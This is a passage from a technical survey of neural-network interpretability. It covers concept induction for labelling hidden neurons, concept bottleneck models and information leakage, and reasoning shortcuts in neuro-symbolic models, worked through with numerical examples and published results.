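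The method carries over to other networks. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and set of photographs. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. One was again a crosswalk neuron, which activated on 81% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of others. But six of the 32 labels were "snowy mountain", which was also one of the network's ten output classes.

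### What else activates the neuron

The rule for confirming a label does not depend on how often other pictures activate the neuron. The 2024 study confirmed "central reservation" (the strip that divides a highway) as a label for neuron 43 because 95.5% of central reservation pictures activated it, although 85.0% of other pictures did too. "Fire escape" failed as a label for neuron 23, which was activated by 61.1% of fire escape pictures and 18.3% of others, even though neuron 23 is the better indicator of whether a picture shows the labeled object.

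In these figures, "activate" means any value above zero, so 88.7% of crosswalk pictures activated neuron 1 at least slightly. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, lists the same percentages under "above zero". The notes to the 2024 tables define "activate" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but this cannot be right. If 43 of the last 47 crosswalk pictures had reached 8.72, as the 2023 version says, their average would be at least 8.0, but the same table gives 4.17.

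The follow-up also measured how often pictures without a crosswalk activated the neuron at increasingly high activation thresholds. It used pictures from Google and photographs from ADE20K, for which online workers had added missing object names.

| Required activation, as a share of the maximum | Google pictures without a crosswalk | ADE20K photographs without a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 28.2% | 21.5% |
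| Above 20% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Above 40% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Raising the activation threshold removes most false alarms, but it also misses crosswalks. The median activation of the 47 crosswalk pictures was 4.13, or 38% of the maximum, so a threshold of 40% would miss more than half of them. The crosswalk neuron also did worse on ADE20K than on Google pictures at every threshold above zero, although Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error rates from Google pictures hold or improve on ADE20K.

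They call these percentages "error margins" and interpret them as the chance that a detection is wrong. For a neuron labeled "buffet", the figure at the 20% level is 12.4%, which is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron. But the chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet, the neuron will activate on about 123 of the other 990. Even if it also activates on all 10 pictures of buffets, more than 90% of its detections will be wrong.

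Some of the pictures that wrongly activated neuron 1 showed central reservations, fire hydrants or roads with cars. Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of the road triggered it. Some of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate it were computer-generated, and one showed mostly sky and a sign. These errors would fit a neuron that detects street photographs at least as well as one that detects crosswalks.

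Other neurons are harder to describe with a single concept. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, took every photograph that activated a neuron above 50% of its maximum as a positive example and kept the program's 50 best descriptions. For neuron 5, these yielded 15 concepts, including table, floor, window, ceiling, lamp and painting. The neuron may respond to furnished rooms, or to some texture or arrangement of lines that such rooms share. The test pictures also add noise, since a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a wristwatch with that name.

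A concept may also be spread over several neurons. In the follow-up, three neurons linked to skyscrapers each activated on 52% to 70% of non-skyscraper pictures. All three activated together on 95.4% of skyscraper pictures and only 29.1% of others. Adding a fourth neuron reduced these figures to 80.6% and 13.1%. The 64 neurons can form about 2⁶⁴ groups, which is too many to test, so the team tried only groups of neurons with related labels.

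Fire hydrants are a more extreme case, since only 5.7% of hydrant pictures activated the neuron labeled "fire hydrant". But when Dalal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 64 activations, as is done with concept activation vectors, it recognized hydrant pictures with 92.5% accuracy. The layer therefore contains information that separates these pictures from others, though the classifier may have relied on the street around the hydrant. Sparse autoencoders, which learn combinations of neurons without starting from named concepts, are another way to look for such information.

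### Visual properties at three depths

Object names can describe only units that respond to objects. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) describes units by measured visual properties instead. Earlier work had found that networks trained on farm photographs could often classify a 20 × 20 pixel patch containing little or none of the plant. On WeedCrop, a collection of crop and weed images, the networks classified 91% of such patches correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The new study investigated what the networks' units respond to in these patches.

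The team calculated 338 numbers for each patch, describing features such as edges, texture and the spread of brightness. They divided the range of each number into intervals and stored the results in a knowledge graph. For example, one patch has a value of 0.1225 for one texture filter, which falls in the interval from 0.105 to 0.150. Concept induction then searched for intervals that separate patches with strong activation from those with weak activation, using the same limits of 80% and 20%.

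Each description had to pass a test on patches that the search had not used. Patches that fit the description had to activate the unit significantly more than patches that didn't, and the difference had to be at least medium-sized, which meant a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random patch from the first group activates the unit more than a random patch from the second, minus the chance that it activates the unit less.

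They began with 105,000 combinations of a unit and a family of properties, across five image collections and four types of network. They could test 48,013 of these, and 13,164 passed, or 27.4%. The share fell with depth:

| Properties | Middle layers | Later layers | Deepest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families (average) | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast, direction) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
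| Chebyshev–Fourier (coarse and fine patterns) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |

The first row exaggerates the decline. A language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which families to test in which layers, and the most successful family, edges, was tested only in the middle layers. The share still falls in the other two rows, which compare the same family at all three depths. Deep units may still be meaningful. If they respond to leaves or whole plants, a vocabulary of textures will fit them poorly, just as object names would fit early units poorly.

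The share of successful descriptions was also a poor guide to how much a network relied on background. It was 40.5% for photographs of sugarcane, where networks did only moderately better than chance on patches, and 29.0% for WeedCrop. Few people could recognise a texture value between 0.105 and 0.150 by eye, so these precise intervals are hardly concepts in the ordinary sense. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the associations do not establish which properties influence the networks' decisions.

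### A graph of classes, concepts and layers

In these studies, the ontology or knowledge graph is an input to the search. Chorna and colleagues instead used a knowledge graph to display the result. Their tool, BAGEL, links each class a network can predict to concepts such as "forest" or "snow", and stores one number per layer for each link.

To get these numbers, BAGEL first takes concept labels for each image from human annotations or, where there are none, from CLIP. For each layer and concept, it then trains a simple classifier to predict from the layer's activations whether the concept is present. The forest classifier's average prediction over all wolf images is the layer's number for "wolf" and "forest". BAGEL compares this number with the share of wolf images that show a forest. A link is green if both numbers reach a threshold (normally 0.5), blue if only the share in the images does,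 and red if only the layer's number does.

In a network trained to distinguish huskies from wolves, the links to "forest", "mountain" and "wood" were red in one of the late layers. Chorna and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to associate these backgrounds with one of the animals. Such a network could mistake a husky in a forest for a wolf.

A link could also turn red for a simpler reason. Chorna and colleagues trained the classifiers with equal total weight on images with and without a concept. For a rare concept, this raises the predicted probabilities, which alone could turn the link red. They also say that detecting a concept in a layer does not confirm that the model uses it to decide.

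### Testing whether the network uses the concept

Part of neuron 1's effect on the output can be calculated without an experiment. The neuron is in the last layer before the output, so the network's score for "street" is a weighted sum of that layer's 64 activations plus a constant. If neuron 1 has a weight of 0.5 for "street", an activation of 4 adds 2 points to the score. Concept induction doesn't use these weights, so a neuron could get a confirmed label even if all its weights were close to zero.

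The weights show what the neuron contributes, but not whether the crosswalk causes that contribution. To test this, a researcher could edit the crosswalk out of a street photograph and record the activation of neuron 1 and the score for "street", then do the same for other road markings of the same size. If the activation falls much further when the crosswalk is removed, the neuron responds to crosswalks and not just to streets.

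The score might still fall for reasons unrelated to neuron 1. To check, the researcher could run the edited photograph again while holding neuron 1 at its original activation. If the score returns to its earlier level, the crosswalk affected it through this neuron, but if the score stays low, other neurons also carry the information. In earlier layers, where a unit's effect passes through many more calculations, the researcher can set the unit to zero or replace its activation with one from another image, then run the rest of the network.

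The causal concept effect, introduced in 2019, measures how a concept affects a network's answer by comparing a classifier's predictions on generated images that differ only in that concept. Dalal and colleagues note that the measure depends on how accurately the generating model makes the change, since a model that removes a crosswalk may also alter the asphalt or the shadows. Image editing has improved much since 2019, and OCCAM already relies on it. Recording the activations of labeled neurons on OCCAM's edited photographs would take little extra work.

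## How does a model decide through concepts that people have named?

The crosswalk neuron got its name after training, and the network's answers may not depend on crosswalks at all. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead named the concepts before training. They trained networks to predict those concepts and then compute the answer from the predictions alone.

Such a model has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs one number for each concept. The task predictor, f, takes only these numbers and outputs the answer y:

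y = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues turned an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept's label. People have to label the concepts in the training examples, but not in new examples.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model that tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six concepts. The following formula uses three of them, with invented weights:

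score = 3 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 2 × warm-coloured eyebrow − 1.5

Each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means "Savannah sparrow". Suppose a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest and a white throat, but the encoder misses the stripes. The score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model answers "Le Conte's sparrow". If a user sees the stripes and changes the 0 to a 1, the score rises to 2.5 and the model answers "Savannah sparrow".

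This kind of correction, called an intervention, also explains the mistake, because it shows that the model would have answered correctly if it had detected the stripes. A researcher would have to edit photographs or hold activations fixed to learn the same about the crosswalk neuron. But an intervention tests only f, so it does not show that g's value for "striped chest" depends on the stripes in the photograph.

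### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when both are finished. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

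where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds given the wrong species |
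|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models got only about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. When the team instead used linear classifiers to recover the attributes from the ordinary network's activations, as concept activation vectors do, 9% were wrong.

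The concepts also made the models less dependent on backgrounds. In one test, the team pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and then switched the backgrounds. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, compared with 48% for the joint model.

Intervening by supplying the true values of two knee concepts also reduced the error, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from true values. One joint model with a very low λ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, an early sign of the problem now called leakage.

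The bird results need more caution because a "corrected" attribute describes the species and may be wrong for the bird in the picture. The attribute labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the collection had black wings, they labeled every crow black-winged. The team corrected only attributes of visible parts, but still called these results optimistic.

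### Corrections that spread, and tests with known rules

In the original concept bottleneck models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though a bird with a black crown, for example, usually has a black throat too. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) has the model learn hidden groups of birds that look alike, so that correcting one concept also updates related ones.

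Suppose a photographed bird is equally likely to belong to a dark group or a pale group. In the dark group, 90% of birds have a black crown and 90% have a black throat. In the pale group, both figures are 10%. The probability that the bird has a black throat is therefore 50%. If a user confirms that it has a black crown, the probability that it belongs to the dark group rises to 90%, and the probability that it has a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

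On CUB, Park's model identified 72.4% of birds correctly without help and 96.9% after five corrections. A standard bottleneck model with the same image network went from 67.3% to 76.8%. But Park prepared the attributes as Koh and colleagues did, giving every bird of a species the same values. Five correct values therefore reveal a lot about the species, whatever the photograph shows. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of 100 kinds of things, where Park's model averaged 51.0% over all stages of correction and the standard one averaged 45.2%.

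Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on concept-based models used CUB, despite its noisy and missing labels. They built synthetic benchmarks where the true rule is known. In one, models sort drawings of robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by body parts such as feet and knees. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A bottleneck model with exactly the concepts in the rule scored 84.5%, and 92.0% after perfect corrections.

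Real corrections are imperfect, and how much they help depends on which concepts they get wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, both right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect ones, and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

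Their other benchmark asks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. A board is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once, and each of these 27 checks is a concept. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they answered and could pass the rest to a person. An ordinary network could answer 3% of boards, and a standard bottleneck model 80%. With blurrier images, the bottleneck model's share fell to 59%, because small errors add up over 27 concepts. If the model has a 1% chance of getting each concept wrong, it has a 24% chance of getting at least one wrong on a given board.

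The same design now appears in systems built on language models. The language model answers a fixed set of questions about an input, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

### How a concept can carry the answer

Suppose a model has to separate Savannah sparrows from song sparrows with the single concept "striped chest". Both species have striped chests, so the concept should be useless. But if the encoder outputs 0.9 for every Savannah sparrow and 0.7 for every song sparrow, both values are above 0.5 and count as "present", so the concept prediction is correct for every bird. The task predictor can then learn the rule "Savannah sparrow if above 0.8" and classify every bird correctly.

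A user would see the explanation "striped chest: present" in both cases, although the model's answer depends on whether the value is 0.9 or 0.7. If the user confirms the stripes on a song sparrow by changing 0.7 to 1, the model wrongly switches its answer to "Savannah sparrow".

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information about the answer beyond what the concept means. It differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the symbol itself comes to mean something unintended.

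Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. For the last of the ten concepts, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80. A joint model that estimated the same concept from the X-ray had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten, so its single number evidently contained much more information than the concept itself. The independent model's error was 0.79, close to that of the predictor given the true value.

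Joint training encourages leakage because the encoder learns partly from errors in the final answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained only to predict concepts. They trained an encoder on handwritten digits to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They then fixed the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's probabilities for the two concepts. If those probabilities had carried no other information about the digits, the second network would have been right about half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

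The probability that an image shows a 4 also reflects how much the image looks like a 4. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and such differences help to separate the digits. So if a concept's probability predicts a disease, the concept itself may still be unrelated to the disease.

### Measuring leakage and paying to remove it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Their main score for a concept is

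[I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] ÷ H(answer)

where H is the entropy, and negative results count as 0. If the two sparrows are equally common, the answer has an entropy of 1. The predicted value removes all of this uncertainty and the true concept removes none, so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score measures how much a concept's value gives away about the other concepts.

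Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When the team replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model still got every answer right, but the second model's accuracy was 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the main leakage score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

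They found four causes of leakage: a low λ, a predictor f too simple for the task, an incomplete list of concepts, and concept values that can hold more information than the concept needs. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches f, and to train the two parts independently. In the sparrow example, 0.9 and 0.7 would both become 1, so the difference would disappear. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% when the concepts were chosen to be uninformative, as expected for such concepts.

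*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training reduces performance because the two parts cannot adapt to each other. In the results of Koh and colleagues, the independent model's error rate on birds was 4 percentage points higher than the joint model's. Rounding concepts to yes or no can reduce accuracy by less. In Park's experiments, models with yes-or-no concepts were less accurate than models with probabilities, by 0.3 points on birds and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts, but it more than recovered the lost accuracy by learning which concepts occur together.

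Rounding does not make irrelevant concepts meaningful, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could capture much of the structure of the digit images. A predictor can use a combination of such concepts even though no person would accept it as a reason.

### When the list is incomplete

Removing leakage lowers accuracy much more when the concept list lacks something the task requires. In one version of the robot benchmark, the list came from what annotators would have seen in a limited sample, with only six of the ten foot types. The rule depends on whether feet are pointed or flat, but for a robot with an unfamiliar foot, every foot concept on the list is false. Correcting the listed concepts can't add the missing ones, so even with all of them corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others.

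Some designs let extra information through on purpose. Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, represent each concept with many numbers instead of one. They are often more accurate, but their accuracy on CUB barely changed when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on leakage and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

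Another option is a side channel, a set of unnamed units that pass information from the input to f alongside the concepts. The hope is that these units will pick up the missing concepts and leave the named ones pure. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept cleanly, because the side channel may contain the same concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues tested a model with one unnamed unit, that unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named units still leaked.

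*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and few people will accept a much less accurate model. Its main example is a bird model with only 22 named concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed units. This model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the same 22 concepts and no side channel.

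To keep corrections effective, Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. This trains f to use the named concepts, and the side channel to supply what they lack. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were then the same as in the model with no side channel, compared with 2.0 when the penalty was left out.

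This is good evidence that the named concepts still matter in the larger model, but not that they account for its answers, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones. With several concepts corrected, the model was also more accurate than the one without a side channel was with all 22 corrected, so it must have used something besides the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but argues that it can't be fuller for a model without leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong for a model with yes-or-no concepts, because the concepts account for all of its decisions, even though those decisions are worse.

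Which model is better depends on what the user needs to check. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If some information about the spread leaks into the value for "grade", a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly erases that information. A side channel would preserve it, but the doctor still could not see or question it. Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for a task if the concepts cannot predict the answer and no more labels are available.

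A model's response to corrections cannot settle the question either. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the same penalty to an otherwise ordinary network, without training any unit to match a concept label, and corrections improved its answers too. Corrections show that f can use a true concept when a person supplies it, but they reveal little about what g supplies instead the rest of the time.

### Who supplies the concepts

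The knee model's concepts are the most clearly human ones, because radiologists rated all ten and use these features when they grade arthritis. The list is also close to complete, since Margeloiu and colleagues found that a predictor given all ten true values had an error of only 0.16. Most of the bottleneck model's error of about 0.42 therefore comes from estimating the concepts from the X-ray.

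Annotators without special training can describe what they see, as they did for CUB. Their words are human concepts in the ordinary sense, but nobody selected those words for being the ones experts use to make decisions. Annotators also can't list a feature that never appeared in the sample.

Label-free bottleneck models don't use human annotators. In a method that Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2023, a language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, scores how well each phrase matches each image. A simple predictor then learns to predict the answer from these scores. The phrases are readable, but no person has checked that "striped chest" gets a high score when a chest is striped.

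Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on the robots. They gave standard and label-free bottleneck models different concept lists, then corrected the concepts using each dataset's labels.

| Concept list | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after all corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotators' list, labeled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
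| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Corrections made the three automated versions worse. To find out why, the team replaced each model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which didn't change whether any concept was marked present or absent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been using the exact scores, and any correction destroyed that information. Part of the fall may simply be because f was never trained on plain zeros and ones. In either case, a user who corrects such a model's concepts according to what their names mean will often make the model worse.

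*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a method that generates many bottleneck models whose concepts come from the data alone, discards the inaccurate models and picks a small, varied selection from the rest. An expert then chooses the set of concepts that makes the most sense. If only one concept is convincing, the expert can keep it and ask for others that work well with it.

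On artificial data that seven sets of concepts could explain, the best versions of the method found six of the seven among 20 proposals. On hospital measurements, the method found four of five concepts that the researchers had defined, such as a heart rate beyond a safe limit, but missed the one for blood pressure. These tests compared the proposals with known answers, so they don't show whether a doctor would recognise a useful concept among them. They do show that several sets of concepts can fit the same data equally well. Such a model therefore relies on an expert to choose a set that is meaningful to people. If the expert finds none of the proposals meaningful, the model does not use human concepts, even if it is highly accurate.

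## Do the symbols in a neural-logical model keep their human meaning?

Training a concept bottleneck model usually requires people to label the concepts in every training example. Neural-logical models can often do without these labels because people write the task predictor f as a set of rules. The rules connect the concepts to the answer, so correct answers alone can train the network that recognises the concepts. But several meanings of the concepts may fit the same answers.

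### Training a digit recogniser on sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language so that neural networks can supply some of its probabilities. In their main example, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the answer is the sum. The training data gives the sum for each pair of images but never the digits. One rule defines addition:

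addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is X2 + Y2. The network handles only the "digit" part. For each image, it outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The probability of a sum s is then a sum over all the pairs that produce it:

P(s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(s − a)

Here a runs from 0 to 9, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two images, and a term counts as 0 if s − a is not a single digit.

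Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the correct sum is 8. The network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8. It gives the second a 70% chance of being a 5 and a 30% chance of being a 0. The pairs (3, 5) and (8, 0) both add up to 8, so P(8) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

Training adjusts the network's weights by backpropagation to raise P(8). A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 3 raises P(8) by 0.7 times as much, because the second image must then be a 5, which has probability 0.7. For an 8, the second image must be a 0, and the factor is only 0.3. Training therefore shifts the network's prediction for the first image from 8 towards 3, although nobody has labeled it as a 3.

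If the network had started out favouring 8 and 0, the same calculation would have reinforced the wrong pair. Other examples can correct this when a single network reads each image separately. It has to read two 3s the same way, so if their sum is 6, it can only read them as 3 and 3. Pairs of equal digits determine the meaning of every other digit in the same way.

DeepProbLog learned faster and answered more accurately than an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) explains that the ordinary network must handle 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's recogniser needs to learn only ten digits. After a small change to the rules, DeepProbLog could also use the same recogniser to add three-digit numbers.

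### Rules as soft penalties

Summing over every combination of concepts takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts, since just 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses shared calculations. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) avoids the sum by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing the logical connectives with arithmetic.

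A model might use the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". If the network assigns "pedestrian" a truth value of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9, a common formula for "or" gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92. If the correct action is "stop", the rule has a truth value of 0.92 and the penalty is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. Training changes the network to reduce the average penalty.

"For all" also becomes a kind of average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives a formula whose adjustable exponent sets how much exceptions count. If a rule has truth values of 1, 1 and 0.4 in three cases, an exponent of 1 gives the plain average, 0.8, and an exponent of 2 gives 0.65.

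This arithmetic only approximates logic. "Red light or red light" means the same as "red light", but the formula gives it a truth value of 0.99 instead of 0.9. DeepProbLog would give 0.9 for both. According to the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026), DeepProbLog also assigns a probability of zero to any answer that contradicts the rules, whereas a Logic Tensor Network can give such an answer.

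Both kinds of model can explain an answer with a derivation from recognised symbols: the first image is a 3, the second is a 5, and 3 + 5 = 8. In DeepProbLog, the answer depends only on the symbols and the rules, unlike in the mapping networks described earlier. A single derivation can still be incomplete, since 8 + 0 contributed 0.12 of the 0.54 in the example. The larger problem is that the network may not apply the symbol named "3" to images of 3s.

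### Pedestrians and red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that learns from photographs labeled "stop" or "go", under the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network swaps the two concepts, so that the symbol "red light" responds to pedestrians and "pedestrian" responds to red lights, the car still takes the correct action every time because either symbol leads to "stop".

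An ambulance then uses the same network with an added rule that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

| What is in the scene | What the swapped model reports | Action under the first rule | Correct action in an emergency | Swapped model's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
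| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance drives at a pedestrian and waits at an empty crossing. Both rules are correct, and the reasoning from the symbols is valid.

This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies its rules and answers correctly while its symbols mean something unintended. Rounding the symbols to yes or no is the most direct remedy for leakage, but it would not help here because the swapped symbols can already be plain zeros and ones.

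A shortcut does no harm if people only need correct answers to the original task, but it makes the explanations false. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its derivation contains the symbol "red light". That symbol did determine the answer, but anyone who reads its name in the ordinary sense will be misled. Formal verification has the same weakness, because a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" is about the symbol, which in this car responds to red lights.

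### The condition, and a count

Let g be the list of true concepts in a scene, such as (pedestrian, no red light). Let α(g) be the list that the model reports for that scene, and let β be the rule that turns a list into an action. The remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one list and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

With two yes-or-no concepts, there are four possible scenes. A remapping can send each scene to any of four lists, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. Only the empty road leads to "go", so it has to keep its own list. The other three scenes all lead to "stop", and each can take any of the three "stop" lists without changing the action, which leaves 3³ = 27 remappings. One of them is the intended meaning and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one of these shortcuts, the model reports a red light and no pedestrian whenever it has to stop.

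More photographs would not reduce this count, because it is for training data that already contains all four scenes. The count also grows quickly as reasons to stop are added. If stop signs become a third reason, seven lists lead to "stop" and there are 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542, shortcuts.

The network's design can rule out many shortcuts. Suppose a model has to determine whether two handwritten bits, each 0 or 1, differ. Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts if the network reads both bits together. If it reads each bit separately in the same way, the only one left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

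Nobody can count the shortcuts in larger tasks by hand. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, provide a program that estimates the number before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. It also shows that checking for pairs of concepts that could swap meanings is not enough, because a task without such pairs can still allow three or more concepts to rotate, each taking the next one's meaning.

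### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. Marconato and colleagues trained models on digit addition with every combination of digits in the data, and kept 30 of each kind that predicted the sums almost perfectly. 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models and all the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut when the network read both images together, but none had when it read each image separately.

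Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In a second test, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then confuse even digits with odd ones. For example, if it reads a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7, it still gets the correct sum of 12.

The driving test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores in percent, where 100 is perfect. "Spreading" is an extra penalty that encourages the network to use all its concepts equally often.

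| Task and model | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| with concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| with concept labels and spreading | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Even and odd digits, Logic Tensor Network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| with concept labels | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| with concept labels and spreading | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with spreading | 72.1 | 48.1 |
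| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Two of the Logic Tensor Networks score almost the same on answers, 98.1 and 98.2, but one reads nearly every digit correctly and the other almost none. Random guessing would score about 10 on digits, so the second network's score near 0 means it misreads them systematically.

The driving results are less extreme and harder to interpret. A recogniser trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3, so shortcuts probably explain most of the gap between 39.4 and 60.5 but little of the gap between 60.5 and 100. Part of that second gap comes from labelling errors, because annotators marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent in many images where they were present.

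Much of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks, and newer systems such as *DeepProofLog* (2025) are still tested on digit addition. Bortolotti and colleagues added tasks with more complicated logic. In one, a model has to find a pattern shared by pictures of coloured shapes, and it can confuse shape with colour. They concluded that learning high-quality concepts was "a far-from-solved problem", both for neural-logical models and for ordinary networks.

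### What the remedies cost

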